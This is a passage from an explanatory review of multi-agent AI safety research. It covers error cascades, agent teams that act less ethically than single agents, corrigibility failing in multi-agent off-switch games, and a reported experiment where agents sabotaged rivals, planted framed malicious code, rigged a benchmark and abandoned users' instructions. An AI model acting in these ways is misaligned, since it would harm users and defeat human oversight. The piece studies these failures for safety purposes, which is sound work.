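| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

With Llama 70B, the strictest order led to 1,250 fewer approved applications than the most lenient one. Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere gives a range of only 14 points for large models, though that would still be about 800 applications.

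Bajaj and colleagues explain the effect as a cascade, in which an early judgement passes down the chain whether or not it is right. With the small model, the agents agreed about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected about 20% of errors. With the large models, the agents agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors. A bank using the large models might think it had four checks on each loan when in effect it had one.

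The cascade may be simpler than the researchers suggest, and the order of the agents may matter mainly because it determines which role makes the decision. The first agent in a chain works alone, and if the others nearly always agree with it, the chain's approval rate is close to the first agent's own rate. The four roles' approval rates when working alone must then differ by about as much as the chains' rates do, yet the researchers say they are much more similar.

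In the other arrangement, the four agents assessed each application separately and a judge, running on the same model, combined their recommendations. This prevented cascades, but with the small model the committee approved 98.3% of applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Approval rates for different ethnic groups are almost equal when nearly everyone gets a loan, so the system could pass a fairness test while failing to assess risk. This did not happen with the larger Llama model, which approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones.

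The paper's full title says that safety depends on how agents interact and "Not on Model Scale or Alignment", but its results don't support the part about scale. Moving from the small Llama model to the large one cut the range of approval rates from 59 points to 21.7 and kept the judge from approving nearly everyone. The experiments do show that you can't predict much about how one arrangement of agents will behave by testing another. They cover one invented task and models from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

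### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 jobs to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. In ten of the jobs, the system acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. They based these ten jobs on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. One was to propose how a regional bank could increase its market share and profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending.

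The other two jobs involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which false stories were more popular. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A language model graded the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also found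 the single agents more ethical, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The records of the agents' work suggest two reasons. First, managers divided each job into parts, and agents with narrow parts, such as financial projections, did their work without considering ethics. Single agents had the whole problem and always considered ethics. Second, the organisations did not act on objections that some agents raised. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails raising ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In one software run, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and its reviewer approved the method despite having written a more balanced one.

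The gap depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because the single agent and the organisation improved equally. The researchers found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models, although one had low ethics scores even alone and another struggled to send emails in the right format.

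Better models may not be enough to close the safety gap between single agents and teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) tested more capable models on the same kinds of task and found no clear trend in the size of the gap. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. Jones attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves the safety of the whole system to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety problems and more likely to explain them away.

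Shen and colleagues also varied the structure of the consultancy across 90 sampled organisations of three to 16 agents, and found that it made little difference. This seems to conflict with Bajaj and colleagues' claim that structure determines safety. But the consultants could email each other repeatedly, while each loan assessor had one turn in a fixed order, so the order may have mattered less in the consultancy.

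Like the tests by Hagag and colleagues, these results support letting one agent see the whole job. Isolating the specialists would not give any of them that view, and an isolated specialist that noticed a problem would have no other agent to tell.

### Agents that accept correction only when alone

Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that corrigible agents can form a group that isn't corrigible. Each agent in the paper's model can act immediately, ask a person for approval, or drop its plan.

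The person knows what the plan is really worth but makes mistakes. If the plan is worth u, the person approves it with probability e^(u/β)/(e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the person approves a plan worth 1 about 73% of the time and a plan worth −1 about 27% of the time.

The agent doesn't know the plan's value, so its estimate is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent asks for approval when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). Asking helps an uncertain agent because the person knows more, but a confident agent expects to lose from the person's mistakes. If σ and β are both 1, the agent asks when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

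Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign under the same manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. The table shows the value agent 1 expects from each combination of choices.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 drops its campaign |
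|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Agent 1 drops its campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

When agent 2 drops out, agent 1 asks for approval, because it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching. But if agent 2 asks, agent 1 does better by launching, with 0.41 instead of 0.39. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. Agent 1 then has no reason to go back to asking, and both campaigns run without approval. If either agent asked, the manager could run only the other agent's campaign, which the agent that asked expects to lose money.

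The example is sensitive to its exact numbers. The agents' estimates of 0.48 are just inside the limit of 0.5, and the differences that determine their choices are small. The failure also depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, asking would be at least as good as launching, whatever the other agent did.

An earlier version of the paper has an example that doesn't rely on such small differences. Two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both wait for human approval, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act without it, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Agrawal and colleagues count the pair as incorrigible because both will keep acting without approval as long as each expects the other to.

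The agents in the main model can't communicate, but the failure still occurs because each agent's choice changes the value of the other's. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that messages might help agents agree to wait, but could also let them mislead each other.

### Properties that do compose

These results don't mean that every safety property fails when agents work together. Engineers build reliable systems from separate parts by specifying what each part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. They then check that each part's guarantees meet the next part's assumptions. Suppose the email agent's specification assumes that any text it receives is fit for outsiders to read. The file agent can't guarantee this, so engineers would find the problem before connecting the two agents.

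The simplest properties that carry over from single agents to a group are bans on particular actions. If no agent can make a payment, and no combination of their abilities creates a way to make one, the group can't make one either. Limits on totals also carry over if the owner divides the total among the agents. Ten agents that can each spend 100 can spend at most 1,000 together, so if the owner can afford to lose only 500, each agent needs a limit of 50.

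Connected systems can also preserve secrecy, but only under a stricter definition than the one machines A and B met. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed a property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything inside a system that affects what uncleared people will see later. Any system built by connecting restrictive parts is also restrictive. Machine B is not restrictive, because a secret message just before "stop" changes what it announces.

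Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that if every component of a system has non-interference, a related secrecy property, the whole system has it too, provided that no information loops back to an earlier component. They also gave a method for systems with loops. A row of agents that only pass work forward is therefore easier to secure than a group of agents that discuss the work with each other.

Brackin and colleagues describe a rule for untrusted programs. Each program has a secrecy level, receives information only from its own level or below, and sends it only to its own level or above. If the surrounding system enforces the rule, even a malicious program can't leak secrets to people without clearance. The rule suits language models, whose behaviour is hard to guarantee, but it would prevent an agent that is allowed to read confidential files from ever answering a member of the public.

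Agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together when the values of their actions add up. In the advertising example, if the campaigns didn't share a budget, the other campaign would add the same amount to each of an agent's options and wouldn't affect its choice. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but small departures from additivity can break it. An agent that expects its campaign to be worth 0.4, below the limit of 0.5, asks for approval. If running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, its contribution rises to 0.55 and it launches without asking.

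It may also be possible to build corrigibility into the agents' objectives. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes a design in which obeying people and limiting side effects take priority over the task, and proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation that holds even when agents start further agents. The proof applies only to agents built to this design, so it offers little assurance about a network that includes strangers' agents.

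Fair lending and ethical advice are harder to verify because nobody can yet specify them precisely enough to check one agent's guarantees against another's assumptions, so an operator has to test the whole group in the arrangement it will use. Jones found that teams behaved as well as single agents when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system, or when a coordinator published a safety specification for the rest. Having the agents criticise each other's work or discuss it in a group chat did not reliably help.

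## What a network can do that its members cannot

Companies connect agents because a group can sometimes do work that its members can't do alone. That added ability can also make the group more dangerous. For example, a network that finds more flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it.

### Searching for flaws in software

In August 2026, Anthropic compared connected and independent agents at finding security flaws in software. In the connected version, 45 agents received identical instructions to search 15 open-source projects. They could post on a shared forum and review each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. In the independent version, the researchers assigned each agent a part of the code to search.

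The connected agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The connected agents found almost 13 times as many flaws, but only about three times as many per token.

Much of the remaining difference comes from where the agents looked. The independent agents had to search the core code of each project, while the network could search anywhere, and about half of its findings were outside the core. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when counting only flaws in the core. The network found roughly 4.9 core flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found roughly 3.2. The network may have a modest advantage, but 21 findings are too few to establish it.

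Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. However, combining the results would help the network much less than the independent agents. The network found more than half of the flaws they found, and adding the rest would have raised its total only from 266 to 275.

The comparison also can't show how much communication contributed, because the connected agents could choose where to search as well as talk to each other. They built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. A fairer test would give 45 isolated agents the same freedom. Isolated copies of one model might well search the same places, and the forum may help mainly by letting agents divide the work.

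### Building one thing together

Searching for flaws suits a network because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the other agents' work. Anthropic also tested a job in which the parts depend on each other. It gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game.

All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their controls were baffling. Telling the agents which teams to form or appointing one as chief executive made little difference.

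In groups of 80 working on shared code, agents running on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, largely by working separately. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 worked on the same files and still completed most of their changes.

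A network can therefore look well coordinated because its agents have effectively isolated themselves. This avoids conflicts but defeats much of the purpose of connecting them.

### Five ways to organise the same agents

The most systematic comparison of lone agents and teams comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They first used four tests and later expanded the study to six, with 260 combinations of model, test and design. All the designs had the same tools and about the same total amount of reasoning, so a team couldn't win simply by thinking more. There were five designs:

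- Lone agent: one agent does the whole task.
- Independent: three agents each attempt the task separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and combines their work.
- Decentralised: three agents debate the task for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other a limited number of messages.

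The table shows the average share of tasks that four of these designs completed in five of the tests.

| Task | Lone agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

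In the sixth test, which involved running computer systems by typed commands, lone agents completed 34% of tasks, independent agents 35% and centralised teams 28%. Across all six tests, the teams did 0.3% worse than lone agents on average, but results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse.

Financial analysis gained the most from a team of agents because it divides easily. One agent can read news about regulation while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. Making an item in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A lone agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although any agent could have done both at once.

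Dividing such a task also leaves fewer tokens for each turn. Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning. Lone agents took about 7 turns, leaving some 670 tokens per turn, while centralised teams took about 28, leaving about 170. Kim and colleagues estimate that turns grow with the number of agents raised to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than triples its turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in teams building web applications, where tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and then rose.

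Even in financial analysis, most of the gain came without communication. Independent agents, which exchanged no messages, raised the success rate from 35% to 55%, which is 20 of the 28 percentage points that the centralised team gained. They may have done better simply because three answers joined together cover more of what the examiners were looking for. Communication and central direction added the other 8 percentage points.

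### How errors grew

The study's best-known figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. In the later version, Kim and colleagues explain that these figures estimate how much extra computing work the failures caused, based on records of the agents' activity. They don't mean that independent agents got 17 times as many tasks wrong, so they are weaker evidence against isolation than they seem.

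Task failures rose far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. In the four original tests, lone agents failed on 53% of tasks, centralised teams on 54% and independent agents on 63%, or about 1.2 times as often as lone agents.

Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors, and communication did help reduce them. Designs in which agents or an orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than lone agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more. But the independent design was a poor version of isolation, because the system joined the three answers without comparing them first. A simple vote might have removed some of the errors without letting the agents communicate.

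*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a method in which one model attempted each question five times and the most common answer was used. The attempts could not influence each other, so they resembled five isolated agents with a vote at the end. This method mostly beat teams designed by software, some of which cost ten times as much. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where teams running on the strongest models did better. A team designed by experts also did well on a financial puzzle that the researchers had built to divide neatly among agents.

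### When a team is worth having

Kim and colleagues offer a rule for predicting whether a team will help, which is that teams tend to help when a lone agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and to hurt when it succeeds on more. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × b,

where b is the lone agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at b = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The reasoning is plausible, because a team has fewer mistakes left to correct when its members are already good. The study's 2026 journal version even has the title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

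The exact threshold is much less certain. The estimate of 0.040 is so imprecise that the true value could be negative. The evidence for the 0.236 also weakens once the analysis accounts for many of the results coming from the same six tests. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a lone agent in 15 of 16 further comparisons, but each comparison used only 20 tasks.

The rule did poorly in a later test on customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a lone agent with a team in about 7,950 simulated conversations about flights, shopping and telephone problems. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. The rule predicted that the team would win the two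 comparisons in which the lone agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team lost them by 13 and 22 points.

The team had a serious handicap because its orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database agent's tools. Only 25% of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi found a repair that raised this to 72% in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the full experiment. With a different simulated customer, the team won by 10 points instead of tying. These results are evidence against this particular team more than against teams in general.

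Splitting the work did not make the customer-service system noticeably safer either. The team made a wrongful change to the database in 43 of 1,950 conversations and the lone agent did so in 55, a difference that could easily be chance. The team failed to make a necessary change in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for the lone agent. The team also cost between 1.4 and 3.1 times as much to run.

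Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the data processing inequality to give a theoretical reason to expect lone agents to do well. Let X be everything an agent has read about a question, Y the correct answer, and M a message that the agent writes from X alone. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X), which means that a summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. A lone agent that makes perfect use of its material therefore has an advantage over a team that passes summaries around. Real agents lose track of long documents, so a short summary can still help them, and a team can also win by using more computation. Tran and Kiela found that when lone agents and teams did equal amounts of reasoning, lone agents matched or beat teams on questions that took several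 steps to answer.

Sharing work has a clearer benefit when agents can check and reuse each other's progress. *WybeCoder* (2026) had agents write programs and proofs that the programs were correct. A team of agents divided each problem into smaller goals and shared its progress. Giving more computing to one copy of the team was worthwhile up to around 1,200 calls to the model, after which it was better to start a second, separate copy. For agents that worked in sequence, the limit was about 22 calls. Such a network can make good use of far more computing, which makes it more productive and also raises the limit on what it could do if someone misused it.

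### General ability from many limited agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, take the idea of networks outperforming their members much further. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a network of agents that are each far more limited. They call this "patchwork AGI". Like Drexler's range of services, it would spread general ability over many parts, but it could arise without anyone planning it. The argument has five premises:

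1. No single agent has all the skills that general intelligence requires, but different agents have different skills.
2. Specialised agents are cheaper than one very powerful model for most jobs, so businesses will create many of them.
3. Common standards for communication will let agents find each other, delegate tasks and buy each other's services.
4. Agents that combine their skills can do things that none of them can do alone.
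5. With enough agents and connections, the combined skills could cover everything that people do.

The claim that single agents lack important skills has become weaker. In 2025, part of the evidence for it was that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but the best models now can. Agents may also differ less than their job titles suggest, because so many run on the same few models, though they still differ in their tools and permissions. Tomašev and colleagues describe a financial report for which one agent searches for news, another extracts figures from company filings, a third runs the calculations and an orchestrator combines the results. The group can do the job although no member has all the tools. A single general agent with the same tools might do it too, so the example shows that a network can combine its members' abilities, but not that it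 is more intelligent than they are.

The economic premise is convincing for routine work, where a business has no reason to pay for the most powerful model, but less so for work that agents have to discuss. The centralised teams that Kim and colleagues tested took nearly four times as many turns as a lone agent, so specialists that cost a third as much per turn would still have been more expensive. Cheap specialists make most sense when a task can go to one of them in a single hand-off.

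Common standards let agents exchange messages, but they don't ensure that the agents cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* gave eight language models the goal of maximising their group's revenue, in a setting where they lost nothing by helping the others. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Clear rules for communicating roughly doubled the results of the less competent models, and small rewards for sharing helped the uncooperative ones, so developers may be able to solve this problem.

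The evidence on combining skills is mixed. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Most of these groups failed to use what their members knew, though the Mythos 5 result suggests this weakness may not last.

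A team of weaker agents also doesn't seem to match one strong agent. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that teams running on GPT-4o did worse than a single agent running on the newer GPT-5, even though the teams used more than twice as many tokens. When Kim and colleagues mixed models under an orchestrator, the teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. But these mixed teams mostly combined stronger and weaker models, whereas the patchwork argument is about agents that are good at different things. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can do more together than two surgeons, and these experiments didn't test that kind of team.

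The step from a wider range of skills to general ability is the most speculative. Each new specialist extends what the network can do, but some tasks need one agent to keep track of the whole problem, which adding specialists doesn't provide. Tomašev and colleagues present patchwork AGI as a possibility to prepare for, and the evidence so far doesn't support a stronger claim.

But their safety concern doesn't depend on the network becoming fully general. A network could gain a single dangerous ability that none of its members has, as with the file and email agents. This could happen suddenly if a better orchestrator combined skills that had been available for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near a general intelligence, but they got further by pooling their work.

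Tomašev and colleagues call communication a prerequisite, so isolation would block the argument. But they also point out that people could be part of the patchwork, doing narrow tasks without knowing the wider purpose. If a company isolates its agents and has employees carry results from one to another, it still combines the agents' skills, although the process is slower and an employee might notice that something is wrong.

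### What isolation costs

How much is lost by isolating agents depends on the work. For the software repair or customer-service jobs in these experiments, a company would have lost nothing by using a lone agent, and would often have saved money. For financial analysis, isolated agents whose answers were combined would have kept most of the benefit of a network. The loss is greatest when agents need to build on each other's progress, as in writing proofs, or to divide a large search between them.

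Leaving work undone can itself cause harm. Suppose connected agents would repair 50 more software flaws a month than isolated ones, and each repair prevents an expected loss of 2 units. Isolation then adds 100 units of expected loss a month, because attackers can exploit the unrepaired flaws. Isolation is safer only if connecting the agents would cause more than 100 units of additional harm a month. When agents process invoices, unfinished work mostly causes delay and expense, so even a small risk from connecting them might not be worth taking.

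Tomašev and colleagues describe a related tension in their proposal to separate a whole market of agents from the outside world. The market is valuable because the agents can affect the world, but every channel they use to do so can also carry harm. They prefer a barrier with a few controlled openings to a complete seal, partly because sealing the market completely would make it less realistic.

Users who have to copy information between five isolated, specialised agents may also abandon them and give the whole job to one powerful general agent. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, but the incentive is clear, since a lone agent with all the tools did better than the team in most of the customer-service tests and cost less.

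Moving work from isolated agents to a general agent could cancel the benefit of isolation. In the earlier example, 100 isolated agents had an expected loss of 1 unit a day, and a network doing the same work had 1.5. Suppose a general agent doing all of that work would have an expected loss of 3. If users move a share s of the work to it, the total expected loss is (1 − s) × 1 + s × 3 = 1 + 2s. This exceeds the network's 1.5 when s is greater than 0.25.

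The figure of 3 is invented, and a general agent might do better because it sees the whole request. But it also has every permission that the specialised agents would have divided among them.

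## When communication makes agents safer

Isolation can also cause accidents that a message would have prevented. Agents acting in the same place may clash if they can't announce what they are about to do. If an agent has made a mistake or lacks a crucial fact, another agent that knows better can't tell it. Engineers faced both problems long before language models existed, and aviation offers the clearest example of avoiding clashes.

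### How two aircraft avoid choosing the same direction

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance unit called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). According to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet on the system, airlines and authorities began developing such devices after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Some early designs needed no cooperation from the other aircraft, but they proved impractical. One major problem was that two aircraft on a collision course have to make compatible manoeuvres, which requires a reliable link between them.

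TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose replies include their altitude. It then divides the distance to each aircraft by the closing speed. Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles a second, have 40 seconds left. If the danger becomes acute, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and their units can't communicate. If each unit chooses at random whether to climb or descend, both choose the same direction half the time. A simple rule such as "always climb" is worse, because identical units would choose the same direction every time.

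TCAS units avoid this by exchanging messages. A unit that has chosen to climb sends a message restricting the other aircraft to descending, and repeats it every second while the danger lasts. Before choosing a direction, each unit checks whether it has received such a message, and if so it normally chooses the opposite direction to the sender's. One unit usually detects the danger slightly earlier and so chooses first. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number then reverses its choice.

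A rule fixed in advance can do some of this work without messages, as drivers show by keeping to one side of the road. If each aircraft knew the other's number, the rule could be that the aircraft with the higher number always descends, but this would sometimes send the upper aircraft down through the path of the lower one. With messages, the unit that detects the danger first can choose a direction that suits the aircraft's positions, and the other unit can adapt.

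The FAA reports that TCAS cuts near-collisions by more than 90%, although it also causes a few. This figure covers the whole system, including its ability to detect other aircraft, so it doesn't measure how much the messages contribute. The protection also depends on the other aircraft reporting its altitude correctly and on the pilots following the advice.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. Everyone on both aircraft died. Germany's air-accident investigators, the BFU, found no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned on either aircraft. The timeline below comes from their *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

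| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A computer at the Karlsruhe control centre warns of the conflict. Staff there try to phone Zurich, which is responsible for both aircraft, but can't get through |
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
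| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The controller was working alone at two desks while a colleague rested, and was also guiding a delayed Airbus on another frequency. In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and both aircraft kept descending.

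According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's manual didn't make clear which to follow. It described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres that went against TCAS.

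The Tupolev crew received one message too many, but useful messages also failed to reach the Zurich controller. Karlsruhe's staff tried eleven times to warn Zurich, and the Boeing crew's report would have told the controller about the conflicting advice. The investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. They also recommended that aircraft automatically send the TCAS advice to the ground, so that the controller knows about it.

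The two TCAS units had coordinated a safe plan, but one crew was also taking instructions from someone who wasn't part of that coordination. AI agents could face the same problem if an orchestrator gives one of them a different order after they have settled a conflict between themselves. The operator needs to decide in advance which instruction takes priority.

### Agents with incompatible tasks

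Anthropic studied a conflict between AI agents in an experiment published in August 2026, prompted by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents running on the same model had instructions to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model and watched each group for four hours.

With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Some planted malicious code that appeared to come from another agent.

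How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or never reached a settlement. In many of the successful runs, agents left notes in shared files or in comments attached to code changes. They apologised, explained their instructions, removed their malicious programs and asked for a person to intervene.

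These notes gave the agents information they could hardly have worked out from each other's actions. An agent that finds its work undone can't easily tell an attack from a conflicting instruction. However, the experiment doesn't measure how much communication helped, because Anthropic did not run a version in which the agents couldn't leave notes. The difference between models shows only that being able to leave a note isn't enough. The agents also have to consider why the others are acting as they are.

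The truce figure also makes the outcome look better than it was. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. In several others, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. The agreement stopped the damage to the server, but nobody had asked the users if they accepted the result.

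Isolation would have prevented the conflict if each agent had worked on its own copy of the server. The company could then have chosen among three finished programs, which is far better than having three agents sabotage each other. But if the agents had to share the server, banning messages would have left the conflict in place and removed a peaceful way to end it.

### Taking turns

Agents can also clash when their instructions are compatible but they need the same limited resource. In one run of Anthropic's job-queue test, described earlier, agents with no other way to coordinate sent about 20,500 requests for each job the system accepted.

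Agents that can't communicate can flood a shared system with requests even if none of them is hostile. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks requests at random, so each agent gets 10% of the slots. An agent that sends two requests a second raises its share to 2/11, or about 18%, as long as the others don't respond. If all ten do the same, each is back to 10% and the system has twice the traffic. An agent that can't consult the others has a reason to keep increasing its requests, even though all of them would be better off taking turns.

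Anthropic suggests giving such agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, but says success would depend on their instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate. However, in another of its experiments, agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

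Messages work well between aircraft partly because neither crew gains by breaking the agreement. An agent in a queue, however, can gain by promising to wait and then pushing ahead. The promise is therefore more reliable if the queue enforces it, for instance by accepting only one request a second from each agent. Such a limit would prevent the flood of requests even if the agents couldn't communicate, so messages are not always the simplest remedy.

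### What a second checker is worth

Agents can also use messages to correct each other's mistakes. Suppose a batch of documents contains 1,000 errors, and the first agent to check it misses 10% of them, or 100. A second agent, which also misses 10% of all errors, then checks the same documents. If the two agents' failures are independent, the second misses 10 of the remaining 100, so 1% of the original errors get through. If their failures overlap and the second misses half of those 100, 50 errors, or 5%, get through.

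The second check is useful in both cases. Each agent misses 10% of all errors either way, so testing them one at a time wouldn't show which case applies. The operator has to compare the errors each one misses.

Two agents checking the same work can miss the same errors even if they never influence each other, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose a tenth of the errors are hard, and each agent misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones. Each agent's overall miss rate is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10%. But the chance that both miss an error is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%, more than three times the 1% it would be if their failures were independent.

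Checking requires some communication, since the checker has to receive the work and report what it finds. But communication between checkers can make them less independent. In the loan experiments by Bajaj and colleagues, agents that read each other's assessments nearly always agreed, so later agents corrected few mistakes. An operator who wants separate opinions should collect each checker's answer before showing it the other answers.

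### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Keeping the checkers apart doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which tested a method engineers were already using in aircraft and railway signals. Several teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. The method should be very reliable if different teams make different mistakes.

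Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass 200 test cases before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested program.

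Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults the researchers found affected more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. The programmers had the same gaps in their knowledge of geometry and computer arithmetic, so they made the same mistakes without passing them to each other. Students from both universities made these errors.

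Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one fairly small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and had not concluded that using several versions was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a partial replication by Hatton that also found no independence, and later work by Hatton showing that several versions can still improve reliability. The experiment therefore counts against assuming that separate work produces separate mistakes, though a second check can still help.

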